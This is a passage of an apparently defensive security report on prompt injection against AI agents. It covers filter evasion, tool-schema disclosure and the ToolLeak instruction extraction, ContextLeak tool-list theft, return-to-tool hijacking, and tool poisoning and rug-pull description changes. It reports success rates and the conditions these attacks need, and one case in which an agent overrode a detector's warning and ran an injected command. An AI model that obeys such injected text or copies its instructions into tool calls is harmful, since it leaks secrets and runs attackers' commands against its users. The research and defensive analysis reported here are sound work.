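A detection filter is a separate model that reads incoming content and flags likely injections. Developers can add one without retraining the agent, and it will stop many copied attacks. But an attacker can revise the text until it gets past the filter and the agent follows it. Nasr and colleagues did this with success rates above 90 percent against three filters, including Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent against a fourth, PIGuard. One successful text looked like a company policy on record-keeping, and a filter that blocked it would also have blocked many real policies.

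Filters that block injections can also keep the agent from finishing the user's task. PromptGuard discards the whole document it flags, including the information the agent needs. In one of the static tests by He and colleagues, it cut the attacker's success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46 percent to 0.24 percent, but it also cut the share of user tasks the agent finished from 32 percent to 16 percent.

A filter does better when its designer knows what to look for. Rahman and Kim told a small model which ways of leaking a secret to watch for, and it caught all 80 of their reworded injections without flagging any clean pages. They call this an upper bound because they wrote the filter's instructions with those attacks in mind. Instructions in the agent's own policy had the same weakness. A ban on sending the secret "in any form" cut GPT-4o's leaks from 32 percent to zero, but leaks rose to 49 percent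 when they removed that phrase and kept a list of specific methods.

When Zhao and colleagues combined a filter with fixed rules that checked each tool call before it ran, no LivePI attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex. They wrote the rules to stop the attacks in their own test and do not claim that they protect against attacks in general.

### Making decisions with a low rate

A low attack success rate is good evidence that a model will resist attackers who reuse known injections. When Nakibly replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub, four of five models ignored all of them, and better training should make the remaining failures rarer. Comparing rates is also a reasonable way to choose between two models, if both rates come from the same test and the chosen model still completes its tasks.

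Even a low success rate can mean many hijacks if an attack reaches many agents. Someone who emails the same injection to 10,000 people, all using an assistant that obeys it 1 percent of the time, can expect about 100 successes on average. That average holds even if the failures cluster.

By a standard statistical rule, if a test finds no successes in n independent attempts drawn at random, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts, that limit is about 0.4 percent, or one in 240. The rule also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker who has read about the test will try something else.

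A one-in-240 chance that an injection succeeds may be tolerable for a hobby project with nothing to steal. But if an agent holds a company's deployment credentials, an attacker has a reason to file 240 bug reports containing injections, so the developer has to limit what the agent can do with those credentials, however low the success rate is.

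## How attackers learn an agent's tool schemas

Schema disclosure, in which an outsider learns an agent's tool schemas, often requires no attack. Developers publish many schemas on purpose and release others by mistake, and agents mention their tools in ordinary answers. When none of this has happened, an attacker may still be able to get the model to copy out its schemas.

### Schemas that developers publish

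Claude Code's users restrict its tools by name, so Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists the names, describes what each tool does and marks the ones that require permission. Withholding the names would take that control away from users. The package that developers install also contains a file that defines the built-in tools' arguments.

The reference summarizes each tool but leaves out the longer description that the model receives. A developer's blog post, *Claude Code Tools*, published those descriptions for all 18 tools that Claude Code had on 9 December 2025. Claude Code assembles the model's input on the user's computer, so the schemas are hard to hide from a curious user. The schemas of an open-source agent are even easier to get. Anyone can read the tool schemas of Cline, one of the six coding agents that Xie and colleagues tested, in its code.

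MCP servers publish their schemas automatically because clients discover tools by requesting the list. According to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, developers generally intend these servers to run on one machine or inside a trusted network, and the standard doesn't require them to authenticate clients. If a server without authentication is on the public internet, any client can request its tool list. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* shows a single request, with no login, returning every tool's name, description and argument definitions. All MCP servers answer the same kind of request, so one program can query every server it finds.

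The security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 gave out their tool lists without authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet in July 2026, confirmed 640 live servers and tested 414. Of those 414, 91.8 percent did not use OAuth, a standard way to control access. Some may check callers by another method, so the share open to anyone may be lower. The 640 confirmed servers had 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls.

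Both scans cover only servers that strangers can reach, so they miss the many on private networks. They also include servers that companies deliberately offer to the public, with tools they want people to find. In the July study, 41.6 percent of the confirmed servers disappeared between one scan and the next, within three days. An attacker also can't tell from a server's tool list which agents use it, and still has to work out whose agent to target.

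### The Claude Code source leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had published internal source code for Claude Code by mistake. The leak came through version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry for software packages. The package included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compact code users run to the original code programmers wrote. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source, nearly 2,000 files.

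Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file and posted about it on X. Within hours, people had copied the code to GitHub. npm no longer offers the version, but The Hacker News (2026) found one public copy still online in early April. By then, GitHub users had copied it 82,000 times.

Anthropic said that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak did not include the Claude model's weights either. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. The company made a similar mistake in February 2025 with an early version of Claude Code, and removed the software and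 took the public code down.

The leaked files contained the program around the model, including the code for reading files, running shell commands, sending requests to the model, and starting helper agents. They also described features that Anthropic had not announced, such as a mode in which Claude Code keeps working in the background without waiting for its user.

The leak added little to what outsiders could already learn about the tool schemas. Anthropic's documentation named the tools, and the December list reproduced their descriptions. Security researchers worried more about the rest of the code. Paz pointed to non-public details of how Claude Code connects to Anthropic's internal systems. The security company Straiker pointed to the code that condenses a long conversation to fit the model's context, because an attacker who studies it could write text that survives this step.

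Claude Code can add fake tool definitions to its requests to spoil the data of competitors who try to train models on its outputs. An outsider who captures a tool list from these requests therefore can't assume that every tool on it is real. The decoys would do little against an attacker who has the source code and can see which definitions are fake.

Criminals also used the leak to spread malware that steals data, which the security company Zscaler found on GitHub packaged with what looked like the leaked code. These copies were a more immediate danger to people curious about Claude Code than the leak was to its users.

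### What an agent tells its users

A useful agent tells people what it can do when they ask, and it may also name its tools when something goes wrong. Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that it can't refund an order older than 30 days without a manager's approval. The customer has learned that the assistant can issue refunds, that refunds have a time limit and that a manager can override it. If the program shows the customer a raw error message, the message may contain the refund tool's exact name and the argument that failed the check.

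Developers can write vaguer error messages, but some of this disclosure helps the user. Xie and colleagues note that coding agents show a preview of each tool call and its arguments. Users need this information to decide whether to approve a call.

Customers collect only fragments this way, and some may be wrong, because a model can describe a tool that it doesn't have. To get the complete list of schemas in a chat, an outsider would have to make the model recite its instructions, which developers train models to refuse. Xie and colleagues tried nine existing methods for getting those instructions through the chat, on 25 combinations of a commercial agent and a model. The simplest method, a plain request, got some of the text on three combinations. Most of the other methods also got nothing on most combinations.

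### Getting a model to copy its instructions into a tool call

Xie and colleagues then got around the refusals with a method they named ToolLeak. A model that has learned not to recite its instructions in a chat may still copy them into a tool call, because it seems to treat the arguments as a form to fill in. The attacker offers the agent a tool whose required argument is the agent's own instructions. The model copies them in, and the agent's program sends them to the attacker's tool. Those instructions include the descriptions and arguments of built-in tools such as the shell.

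The researchers list five conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The instructions are in the model's context when it writes the arguments.
2. The agent is connected to a tool whose description the attacker controls.
3. At least one required argument can hold text that is useful to the attacker. A choice between "celsius" and "fahrenheit" could not.
4. The attacker can see the arguments.
5. The agent does not reliably remove its own instructions from the arguments before it sends them.

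An attacker can meet these conditions on their own computer, which is easier than meeting them on a victim's. They install the same product, connect it to a tool whose arguments they define, and read the arguments the model sends. The vendor still decides what goes into the context and whether to filter the arguments, but it can't leave out the schema of a tool the model needs to call, and a filter has to catch paraphrases as well as exact copies.

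The vendors of most of these agents keep their instructions private, so the researchers had no original text to compare with. For a first test, they built imitations of the six agents from a public collection of leaked prompts. The collection included tool definitions for Claude Code, Trae, Cursor and Copilot. An attacker could start there without extracting anything, although only the companies can confirm that the text is exact.

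The researchers scored how closely the extracted text matched the reference text in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. ToolLeak scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on the six imitations, and no other method scored above 0.70. The gap is real, but the scores are hard to interpret as shares of the text recovered, because the weaker methods often produced only fragments or refusals and still scored around 0.6. On a second measure, of wording, ToolLeak's text was closest to the reference on every agent but far from identical.

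For the real products, the researchers made ten attempts with each method and kept the one that extracted the most text. They scored it by a ratio they call pseudo-recall:

pseudo-recall = sentences this method extracted / all distinct sentences that any method extracted

A score of 1 means that the other methods found nothing that this one missed, but the prompt could still contain text that no method reached. The researchers also read the extracted text and found coherent instructions, including schemas of built-in tools.

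ToolLeak had the best score on 18 of the 25 combinations. No method extracted anything on five others, and the two where another method beat it both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Copilot with that model, ToolLeak scored 0.13 and the best requests in the chat scored 0.87. The researchers think that Gemini filtered the tool arguments more strictly than its ordinary answers. This did not help much, because the ordinary answers still leaked.

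GPT-5 was best at keeping its instructions secret. Four of the five agents that offered it leaked nothing under any attack method. Xie and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained it not to reveal such text and also cleaned its tool arguments. But in the fifth agent, Cline, GPT-5 leaked its instructions to ToolLeak, so training alone can't explain the other four results. Something in the surrounding software probably helped.

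The extraction test used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers later repeated their hijacking tests on newer products and models but did not report new extraction scores. Newer models may well refuse extraction requests more often, which would make this route harder but leave the others open.

Xie and colleagues treat an agent's instructions as the same in every installation, so whatever an attacker extracts from one copy also describes a victim's copy. This holds well for built-in tools if the versions match, but installations can differ. According to Anthropic's reference, Claude Code's tool for publishing pages requires a paid plan, and its tool for listing other running agents requires version 2.1.224 or later. The tool that starts helper agents appears as `Task` in the December list and as `Agent` in the reference. When a vendor changes its schemas, any attacker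 who has installed the product can get the update too.

### Learning which tools one user has added

Attackers can't use their own copy of the product to find out which extra tools a particular user has connected. That list can itself be private because it may reveal the user's work, interests or employer. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) built malicious tools that request this list from the victim's agent.

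The attacker publishes a malicious tool on a site where people look for agent tools, and the user has to install it for the attack to work. The attacker describes the tool as a normal first step for many tasks, and presents the information they want as something it needs to work correctly. The agent then chooses the tool and fills in the information itself. Encrypting the file where the agent stores its tool list would not prevent this, because the agent has already read the list into its context.

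To write these descriptions, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward when an agent chose its tool, and a larger one when the arguments contained more of the wanted information. It practised on 800 simulated users, and the researchers then tested its tools on 200 others. They also changed the model behind the agent to see whether the same descriptions still worked:

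| Model behind the agent | How often the agent chose the malicious tool | Share of the user's tool names obtained when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training) | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85% | 84% |

With GPT-5.1, the attacker would get about 71 percent of all the tool names, when the total includes users whose agent never chose the malicious tool. The researchers counted only names. An attacker can use a public tool's name to look up its schema, but a private tool's name is only a hint, though possibly a good one if it is descriptive.

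The simulated users had few tools, and the attack obtained a smaller share of the tool names as the number of tools grew. Jia and colleagues also tried 100 attacks on Claude Code itself, which was running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools to choose from. It chose the malicious tool 22 times. Those attacks targeted the agent's memory of earlier sessions, so they don't show how often Claude Code would reveal its tool list.

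Scanning tool descriptions before installation rarely caught the attack. The researchers gave four detectors 200 malicious tools designed to collect tool lists, and each detector missed at least 98 percent. As with the ticker helper, the descriptions contained no obvious instructions for the detectors to find.

### What a schema does not give away

Jia and colleagues used the same technique to steal the user's request and conversation history, and it worked even better. Stealing user data does harm by itself, while a tool schema contains no private messages and normally no passwords.

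Anyone who steals an access key can use the account without the agent until someone cancels the key. Whoever held the tokens from Guan's GitHub attacks could have done this. An outsider who has only a shell tool's schema still needs the agent's model to write the call. If Anthropic's account of the Claude Code leak is right, the leak did not require its customers to replace any keys.

The two kinds of disclosure can happen together when a developer puts a secret in a tool's schema or its configuration. Xie and colleagues cite a survey by Li and Gao of 67,057 MCP servers in six public registries, which found credentials in some registry entries. Anyone who read one of those entries got the credentials along with the tool's description.

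Some MCP servers, as Wiz points out, accept requests from anyone but connect to the system behind them with a stored credential. An outsider can list the tools and call them without ever seeing the credential, because the server uses it to carry out the call. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with no language model involved. Hiding the tool list would leave the tools open to anyone who guessed their names, so the server has to check who is calling.

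### Widely used products and private agents

A company that builds an agent for its own staff can keep much more about it secret than the maker of a popular product can. The attackers in both extraction studies could install the agent they studied, but outsiders cannot install a bank's internal agent.

| What the outsider wants to know | Widely used coding agent | Private in-house agent |
|---|---|---|
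| Built-in tools | Documentation, leaked copies or the outsider's own installation | No copy to examine, though some tools may be standard ones |
| Tools added for one user or company | A malicious tool that the user installs, or a revealing answer | An insider, a server open to the internet, or a revealing answer |
| Which calls run without approval | The documentation gives the defaults, but the user may have changed them | Usually unknown |

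Most in-house agents include some publicly available tools. All developers who use Anthropic's published shell and text editor tools get the same schemas, and a popular MCP server gives all its customers the same list of tools. An outsider can guess that a company's coding agent has a shell and can reach the company's code repository, but is less likely to guess the name or arguments of a private tool that adjusts customers' credit limits.

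How long such a tool stays secret depends on who can talk to the agent. Outsiders can learn little from an agent that sorts incoming mail and never replies, apart from what happens to their messages. An agent that answers customers can disclose something in every reply, and an attacker can keep asking. An open-source project may write its own instructions for an agent that sorts issues, but if it runs the agent through GitHub Actions, anyone can usually read the agent's configuration file in the public repository.

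Employees, former employees and contractors also know the tools. The company can cancel a leaked password within minutes, but to make a leaked schema useless, it would have to redesign the tool and test the agent again. It may never learn of the leak, because an outsider who reads a schema leaves no trace in the company's systems.

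## What knowing the schemas adds to an attack

People who want to keep an agent's tool schemas secret argue that reading them makes it easier for an attacker to get the model to write a harmful call. They give four reasons:

1. The schemas tell the attacker which harmful calls the agent can make.
2. The attacker can name the right tool and its arguments, so the model makes fewer mistakes.
3. The attacker can build an imitation of the agent and practise on it, so the victim receives only text that has already worked.
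4. The schemas show which safety decisions the developer has left to the model.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats schema extraction as a separate attack. The team built an investment assistant from three cooperating agents and tested nine attacks on it. In one, a user who could talk only to the first agent had it forward requests for tool schemas to the other two. Unit 42 advises developers to instruct their agents to refuse such requests. How much refusing protects the agents depends on how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker.

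### Finding out which calls exist

Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, compares hijacked agents to an older kind of software attack. Attackers used to smuggle their own code into a program as data and make the program run it. After engineers found ways to block this, attackers turned to return-oriented programming, which makes a program run fragments of its existing code, called gadgets, in a harmful order. Park calls the agent version return-to-tool. The agent's approved tools take the place of the gadgets, and the injected text determines the order in which the agent uses them.

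In Park's main example, a company's agent sorts support tickets and can query the production database. An attacker files a ticket containing instructions. The agent reads the ticket, fetches authentication tokens from the database and posts them in a public comment thread. It does this through its own account and approved tools, so the company's logs show only routine operations.

Hiding tool names does not protect agents in the way that random memory addresses help protect programs. In return-oriented programming, the attacker has to know the exact address of each gadget, so operating systems now load programs at random addresses to make this harder. A processor can't correct a wrong address, but a model has the schemas in its context and can find the right tool from a description of the goal. A ticket can therefore ask for the tokens to be put in a comment without naming the comment tool.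 Giving every tool a random name would not help either, because the model would read the new names and descriptions too.

The schemas of general tools also reveal little. An attacker who wants data from a database would learn more from its table names, which the agent can often look up itself.

Exposed schemas are more useful to an attacker when they identify the software behind a tool, because the attacker can then look up its known flaws instead of searching for new ones. Park describes a popular MCP server that was supposed to give agents read-only access to PostgreSQL databases. A way around the restriction had been public for more than a year, but Docker Hub still offered the vulnerable version, which people had downloaded more than 100,000 times. Trend Micro reported the flaw to Docker in January 2026, and the package disappeared from the site shortly afterwards.

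A schema can also reveal an ability that people wouldn't expect from the tool's purpose. An outsider who didn't know that Notion's search tool also opened web addresses might never have tried Raghuram's attack.

### Naming the tool exactly

Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, tested an attack that named a tool. Their malicious email told an agent to use its Google Drive search tool to find a certain file and email it to the attacker. The file held a password, which the agent had been instructed to keep secret. They made 100 attempts on each of two Llama models, and 99 percent succeeded. The two failures were caused by incorrect tool usage. The test didn't include a version of the email without the tool's name, so it can't show how much the name helped.

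Two other experiments varied what the attacker knew and kept the attack otherwise the same. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, changed the names in the injected message. The message claimed to come from the user and addressed the model, and the researchers compared correct names, wrong names and generic wording. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar test. The table gives the attack success rates:

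| Names in the injected message | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| None ("the model", "the user") | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Correct user only | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model only | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

Knowing both names added 1.9 percentage points in 2024 and 4.1 in 2025. A wrong guess subtracted about 22 points in the earlier test but less than two in the later one. An attacker who doesn't know the names can avoid that loss by leaving them out, so hiding the names deprives the attacker only of the small gain. The same reasoning probably applies to tool names, because an attacker can describe an action without naming the tool, but neither test varied tool names. Debenedetti and colleagues mention knowledge of an agent's tools as a possible advantage for attackers but don't include it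 in their comparison.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing schema knowledge in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which evaluates defences for GPT-4o against two of AgentDojo's attacks. The standard attack tells the agent to carry out the attacker's goal before the user's task. In the paper's example, the other attack also names the tool to call and the value of each argument.

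| Defence | Standard message | Message that also names the tool and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 34.2% |
| Spotlighting | 41.7% | 19.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 23.7% |
| Injection detector | 8.0% | 14.0% |

In three of the four rows, the attack that used more knowledge did worse. This is only weak evidence that schema knowledge hurts an attacker, because the figures come from separate tables. Only one table gives the version of GPT-4o, so the two columns may describe different versions. The messages may also differ in other ways.

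Still, the result is a reason to doubt that exact names help much. A plausible explanation is that a paragraph of call details may look less like something a user would write. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar pattern on another benchmark, where GPT-4o obeyed plain requests more often than the same requests with an emphatic order to ignore all previous instructions. They suspect that developers have trained recent models to ignore openly malicious text.

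No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of knowing the tool schemas by changing only whether the attacker has read them and keeping the agent, the goal and the rest of the wording fixed. Such a test would take little work, because AgentDojo already contains attack messages written with and without that knowledge. Its page on PyPI, the Python package index, uses the attack with tool knowledge as its example of how to run the benchmark.

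Exact tool names might matter more for attacks that need several steps. One of AgentDojo's attack goals has the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never completed both parts in the 2024 tests, and often did only one. A message that spelled out each tool call might have worked better. AgentDojo stores the correct sequence of calls for every attack goal, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using these sequences to design stronger attacks.

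### Practising on a copy

Xie and colleagues went furthest in using what they had learned about an agent to attack it. After recovering the instructions and tool descriptions of six coding agents, they tried to make each agent run an attacker's command through its built-in shell. The user had asked only for a maze game, but the agent was already connected to a tool that the attacker controlled. The agent called this tool because of its description, and the result contained an instruction to run the command.

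The researchers adapted one template to each of the six agents, using what they had recovered. They inserted the name of the agent's command tool, copied the formatting of its instructions and avoided wording that made that agent refuse. On the older versions they tested, the attack succeeded in at least two of ten attempts for each of the 25 combinations of agent and model.

Their comparisons don't show how much the recovered details contributed, because they never ran the full attack without those details. They tried three generic attacks taken from benchmarks, which almost never worked. But those attacks also differed in their wording and put all their text in the tool's description, so the missing details were only one possible reason for the failures. A fourth comparison put the content of the tailored attack into the description alone, and it worked at least once on only 7 of the 25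 combinations. That shows the effect of putting instructions in a tool's result.

On newer versions, the tailored attack failed in all ten attempts on Claude Code with each of two newer Claude models, and succeeded in at most three of ten on Cursor with newer models. Ten failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. On Cline, Windsurf and Trae with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded every time. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to better models and to a change in Cursor and Claude Code, which now show the model only tool names at first, so the attacker's description doesn't reach it at the start. This change protected users by limiting what the model reads, and outsiders could still learn the built-in schemas.

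Exposed schemas help an attacker more against a private agent than a widely used one, because attackers can practise on their own copy of a widely used agent. With a private agent's schemas, an attacker could build an imitation whose tools have the right names and arguments but do nothing, and connect it to a commercial model. The attacker could then test injections on the imitation repeatedly without triggering alerts at the company, and send the real agent only the text that worked.

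That text might still fail on the real agent, because the attacker may not know which model the company uses, which filters it has added or which calls need approval. Rahman and Kim's injections worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API but failed on ChatGPT. Jia and colleagues' tool descriptions, however, transferred from a small open model to GPT-5.1, so testing on an imperfect imitation is sometimes enough. How well an attack transfers probably depends most on the safeguards around the model, which the schemas do not describe.

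### Seeing which decisions the model makes

Suppose a developer wants an agent to ask the user before it runs risky commands, and adds this argument to the shell tool's schema:

```json
"needs_approval": {
  "type": "boolean",
  "description": "True if the user should confirm this command first."
}
```

The model fills in the argument, and the program asks the user only if the value is `true`. If injected text convinces the model that a harmful command is a routine part of the task, the model will probably write `false`. Strict mode would not prevent this, because it guarantees only the form of the value.

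An outsider who reads this schema learns that the model decides whether a command needs the user's approval. This helps an attacker choose between targets, but it may add little to the attack itself. Text that makes a command look routine could lead the model to set the argument to `false` even if the attacker didn't know the argument existed. The developer can remove the weakness by having the program, rather than the model, decide which commands need approval.

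Xie and colleagues found agents that left safety decisions to the model, though in their general instructions and not in their tool schemas. Trae and Cline told their models to restrict commands, for instance by not running commands from outside sources unless the user confirmed them. With GPT-5, the tailored attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts on Cursor, which had no such rule, and in two of ten on each of Trae and Cline. The researchers attribute this gap to the rules. With the other models that the three agents shared, the success rates differed by at most two attempts in ten.

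If the rules did cause the gap with GPT-5, they protected users even though the attackers had read them, so disclosing a written rule doesn't automatically defeat it. But two successful attacks in ten attempts are far too many when the rule guards a shell.

The older version of Claude Code that Xie and colleagues attacked had a different weakness. A small, separate model correctly flagged the pending command as an injection, but the program passed this warning to the main model only as advice. The attacker's text had already misled the main model, which treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. An attacker who knew the warning was only advice would know to concentrate on the main model. If the program itself had blocked flagged commands, it would have stopped this one, whatever the attacker knew.

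### The case against relying on secrecy

Most users don't know the names of their agent's tools. They ask for a summary or a refund in ordinary words, and the model works out which tools to call. An attacker can rely on the same ability. Levi's GitHub issue, for example, read like an ordinary business request. AgentDojo's attack goals are also plain-language instructions, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that researchers can give them to the agent as ordinary user requests to confirm that it can carry them out.

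The more general argument against relying on secrecy dates to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if the enemy obtains it. Engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and usually take it to mean that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. An army can quickly change a stolen key, but replacing the whole cipher takes much longer. In an agent, the credentials correspond to the key, and the tool schemas are part of the design, which should be safe to make public.

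OWASP, a software security non-profit, gives similar advice in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Anthropic and OpenAI both put tool schemas in the system prompt, so the advice also covers schemas. According to OWASP, the real danger comes from putting sensitive data such as passwords in the prompt, or relying on it for controls such as permission checks.

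Kerckhoffs assumed that a cipher could stay secure when the enemy knew how it worked, but nobody has built a model that reliably resists injections. A developer may therefore want any extra obstacle, even a weak one. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this because it only rules out depending on secrecy. Unit 42's advice to block schema extraction is reasonable as one layer among several, and the team warns that no single measure is enough.

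The danger is that a developer will leave a flaw in place because outsiders don't know about it. One of Unit 42's attacks got another customer's data by changing a reference to it. The tool's schema could show an attacker that such a reference exists. But the only remedy Unit 42 lists for this attack is to scan the tool for vulnerabilities, because the tool has to check whether the customer may see the record. Once it does, knowing about the reference doesn't help the attacker.

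Secrecy also hinders defenders, who use schemas too. A company choosing between two agents can read the schemas to see which one can delete files or send messages. An administrator who knows the tools' names can write permission rules for them and search the logs for calls that a task should not have needed. Outside researchers can look for dangerous combinations, as Li and colleagues did with tools from two public kits.

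These benefits are largest for widely used products, which attract independent researchers. A company that published the schemas of its in-house agent would get little free auditing, because few outsiders have a reason to study the agent. It can instead show the schemas privately to testers it hires.

### Where disclosure matters more, and where less

The value of a schema to an attacker depends on what the attacker could have guessed or tested without it, and on whether anything other than the model can refuse the call:

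| Situation | What disclosure adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common tool, such as a shell or browser | Little | An attacker can guess that it exists and describe the goal in plain words |
| Agent that anyone can install | Little | An attacker can study and practise on a copy |
| Private tool with an unexpected ability | More | An outsider might never think of asking for it |
| Tool with a known flaw that nobody has fixed | More | The schema may identify the software |
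| Private agent where failed attempts raise alarms | More | An attacker can make the failed attempts on an imitation |
| Harmful call that the program always blocks | Almost nothing | No wording changes what the program allows |

The table is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Experiments so far have used older models and mostly tested short attacks with common tools, where knowing the schema should matter least. A test with an unusual private tool and a limited number of attempts might show a larger effect.

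A bank with a private tool for changing customers' credit limits therefore has good reason not to publish its schema. Keeping it private has little downside for the bank, and an attacker without it would have to work harder. But a customer can write "please raise my credit limit" in an email without having seen any schema. If the agent reads that email and can use the tool, the request may be enough to make it raise the limit.

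## When the tool description itself carries the attack

A bank may keep the schema of its credit-limit tool private to stop outsiders from reading it, but outsiders can also write schemas of their own. In tool poisoning, which the security company Invariant Labs described in April 2025, the author of an MCP server puts instructions for the model in the server's tool definitions.

Schema disclosure and tool poisoning call for different defences. The argument for keeping schemas secret applies to a developer's own tools, and secrecy can't protect anyone from a schema the attacker wrote. The two problems overlap when an attacker reads a legitimate tool's schema to imitate it. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that a malicious server obtained user data after copying a legitimate tool's public schema and adding one field.

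### How a description acts before any call

The host normally loads the definitions of all connected servers at the start, so every tool description is in the model's context before its first call. In *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, a post on the software company Zuplo's blog, Totten (2026) cites a Trail of Bits finding that MCP servers can manipulate a model "without ever being invoked".

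Totten concludes that the attack takes effect as soon as the list loads, which slightly overstates it. Loading a description only gives the model more text to read, and harm still requires a call, though not necessarily to the attacker's tool. In cross-server shadowing, a description on one server changes how the agent uses another. For example, it might include an instruction to copy an extra address into every email. The harm then happens through the user's trusted email tool. Reviewing each call to the untrusted server would not catch this, because the attack does not need one. The user could still see the extra recipient by checking the email call.

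Other poisoned descriptions do rely on the attacker's tool. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* gives the example of a simple calculator whose description tells the model to read the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and pass it to the calculator as an argument.

A poisoned tool description can affect every session that loads the server's tools, whatever the user asks for, whereas an injection on a web page affects only the sessions in which an agent reads that page. The attacker can therefore wait for a session with something worth stealing. Cursor and Claude Code have reduced this exposure by showing the model only tool names at first.

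### Instructions in names and defaults

Tool names, argument names and default values enter the model's context along with the descriptions. An attacker can put instructions in any of them, and a reviewer who reads only the descriptions will miss them. An attacker can also use an argument to request data without writing an instruction, as in ToolLeak.

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, tried a short instruction in four places: the tool's name, an argument's name, an argument's default value and the description. They ran each version on 160 GitHub tasks with GPT-4o. The description worked best. It is also the only one of the four with room for ordinary sentences, since names and defaults have to look like code.

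They then used tool descriptions for their main attack, in which the agent finishes the user's task and then makes one more call, to the attacker's logging tool. This call sends the user's request, the name of the last server used, that server's response and the agent's answer. The researchers tested four models, all from 2025 or earlier, on five MCP servers. In the 18 combinations where the model could use the server, the agent made the extra call in 63 to 100 percent of runs. In 16 of these, the share of user tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user judging the agent by its work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

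The attack assumes that the user has connected the attacker's server and that nothing blocks the logging call. Under those conditions, Hu and colleagues also got it to work in one configuration each of Cursor and Claude Desktop.

### A description that changes after approval

An MCP server can change its tool list at any time, so a user who approves a tool has approved only the description it had at the time. In a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described how an attacker could use this against a company's finance team.

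The team builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. It connects the agent to a database of approved suppliers, an email account and an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The team's own service owner approves the outside server, and nobody does a separate security review. The attack then has four phases:

1. A developer at the outside server changes the tool's description. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same. The new text tells the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarize them and attach the summary to its next call, supposedly to help detect fraud.
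2. The agent picks up the new description. In some configurations, a changed description does not trigger a new approval.
3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, using the analyst's own access rights, and sends the summary with the bank-details check.
4. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker. The analyst sees nothing unusual.

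The company permits every call in this chain, since the agent may both read invoices and send requests to the outside server. Microsoft therefore attributes the weakness to the trust between the systems, not to its own Copilot software. It advises companies to review a change to a tool's description as strictly as a change to the agent's system prompt. That makes sense, because the model usually receives tool descriptions as part of that prompt.

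Microsoft presents this as a pattern seen against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it names no affected organization and gives no count. The post also recommends Microsoft's own security products at each phase. The post is good evidence that the attack is feasible, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

How easily an attacker can change a tool description depends on where the tool runs. Totten notes that users can keep a local server at one version, whereas the operator of a remote server decides what it returns each day. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that even a local server can change if its settings ask for the latest version, because the agent then fetches new packages each time it loads. Agent skills, which are sets of written instructions that users add to an agent, are harder to swap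 after approval because they are usually fixed files that someone has to update by hand. But damage from a skill that was malicious from the start can be hard to trace, because logs show that the skill loaded but not which later actions its text caused.

### The same text by two routes

MCPTox, a benchmark published in August 2025, was the first systematic measurement of tool poisoning. AI Central reports that MCPTox ran 1,312 test cases, built on 45 real MCP servers, against 20 agents. The most vulnerable agent, which used OpenAI's o1-mini, had an attack success rate of 72.8 percent. But a test of poisoned tool definitions alone can't show whether a model would have obeyed the same words in a tool's output.

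Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, compared attacks placed in a tool's output with attacks placed in its description. They used AgentDojo's four task suites and gave each agent an extra tool that the attacker controlled. The attack text presented the attacker's goal as a step the tool required. The researchers put this text in the tool's output in one condition and byte-for-byte identical text in its description in the other, keeping the user's task, the attacker's goal and the automatic success check the same. They ran 6,830 attempts on 13 models.

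The table gives each model's attack success rate, averaged over the four suites, starting with the models that best resisted text in the tool's output:

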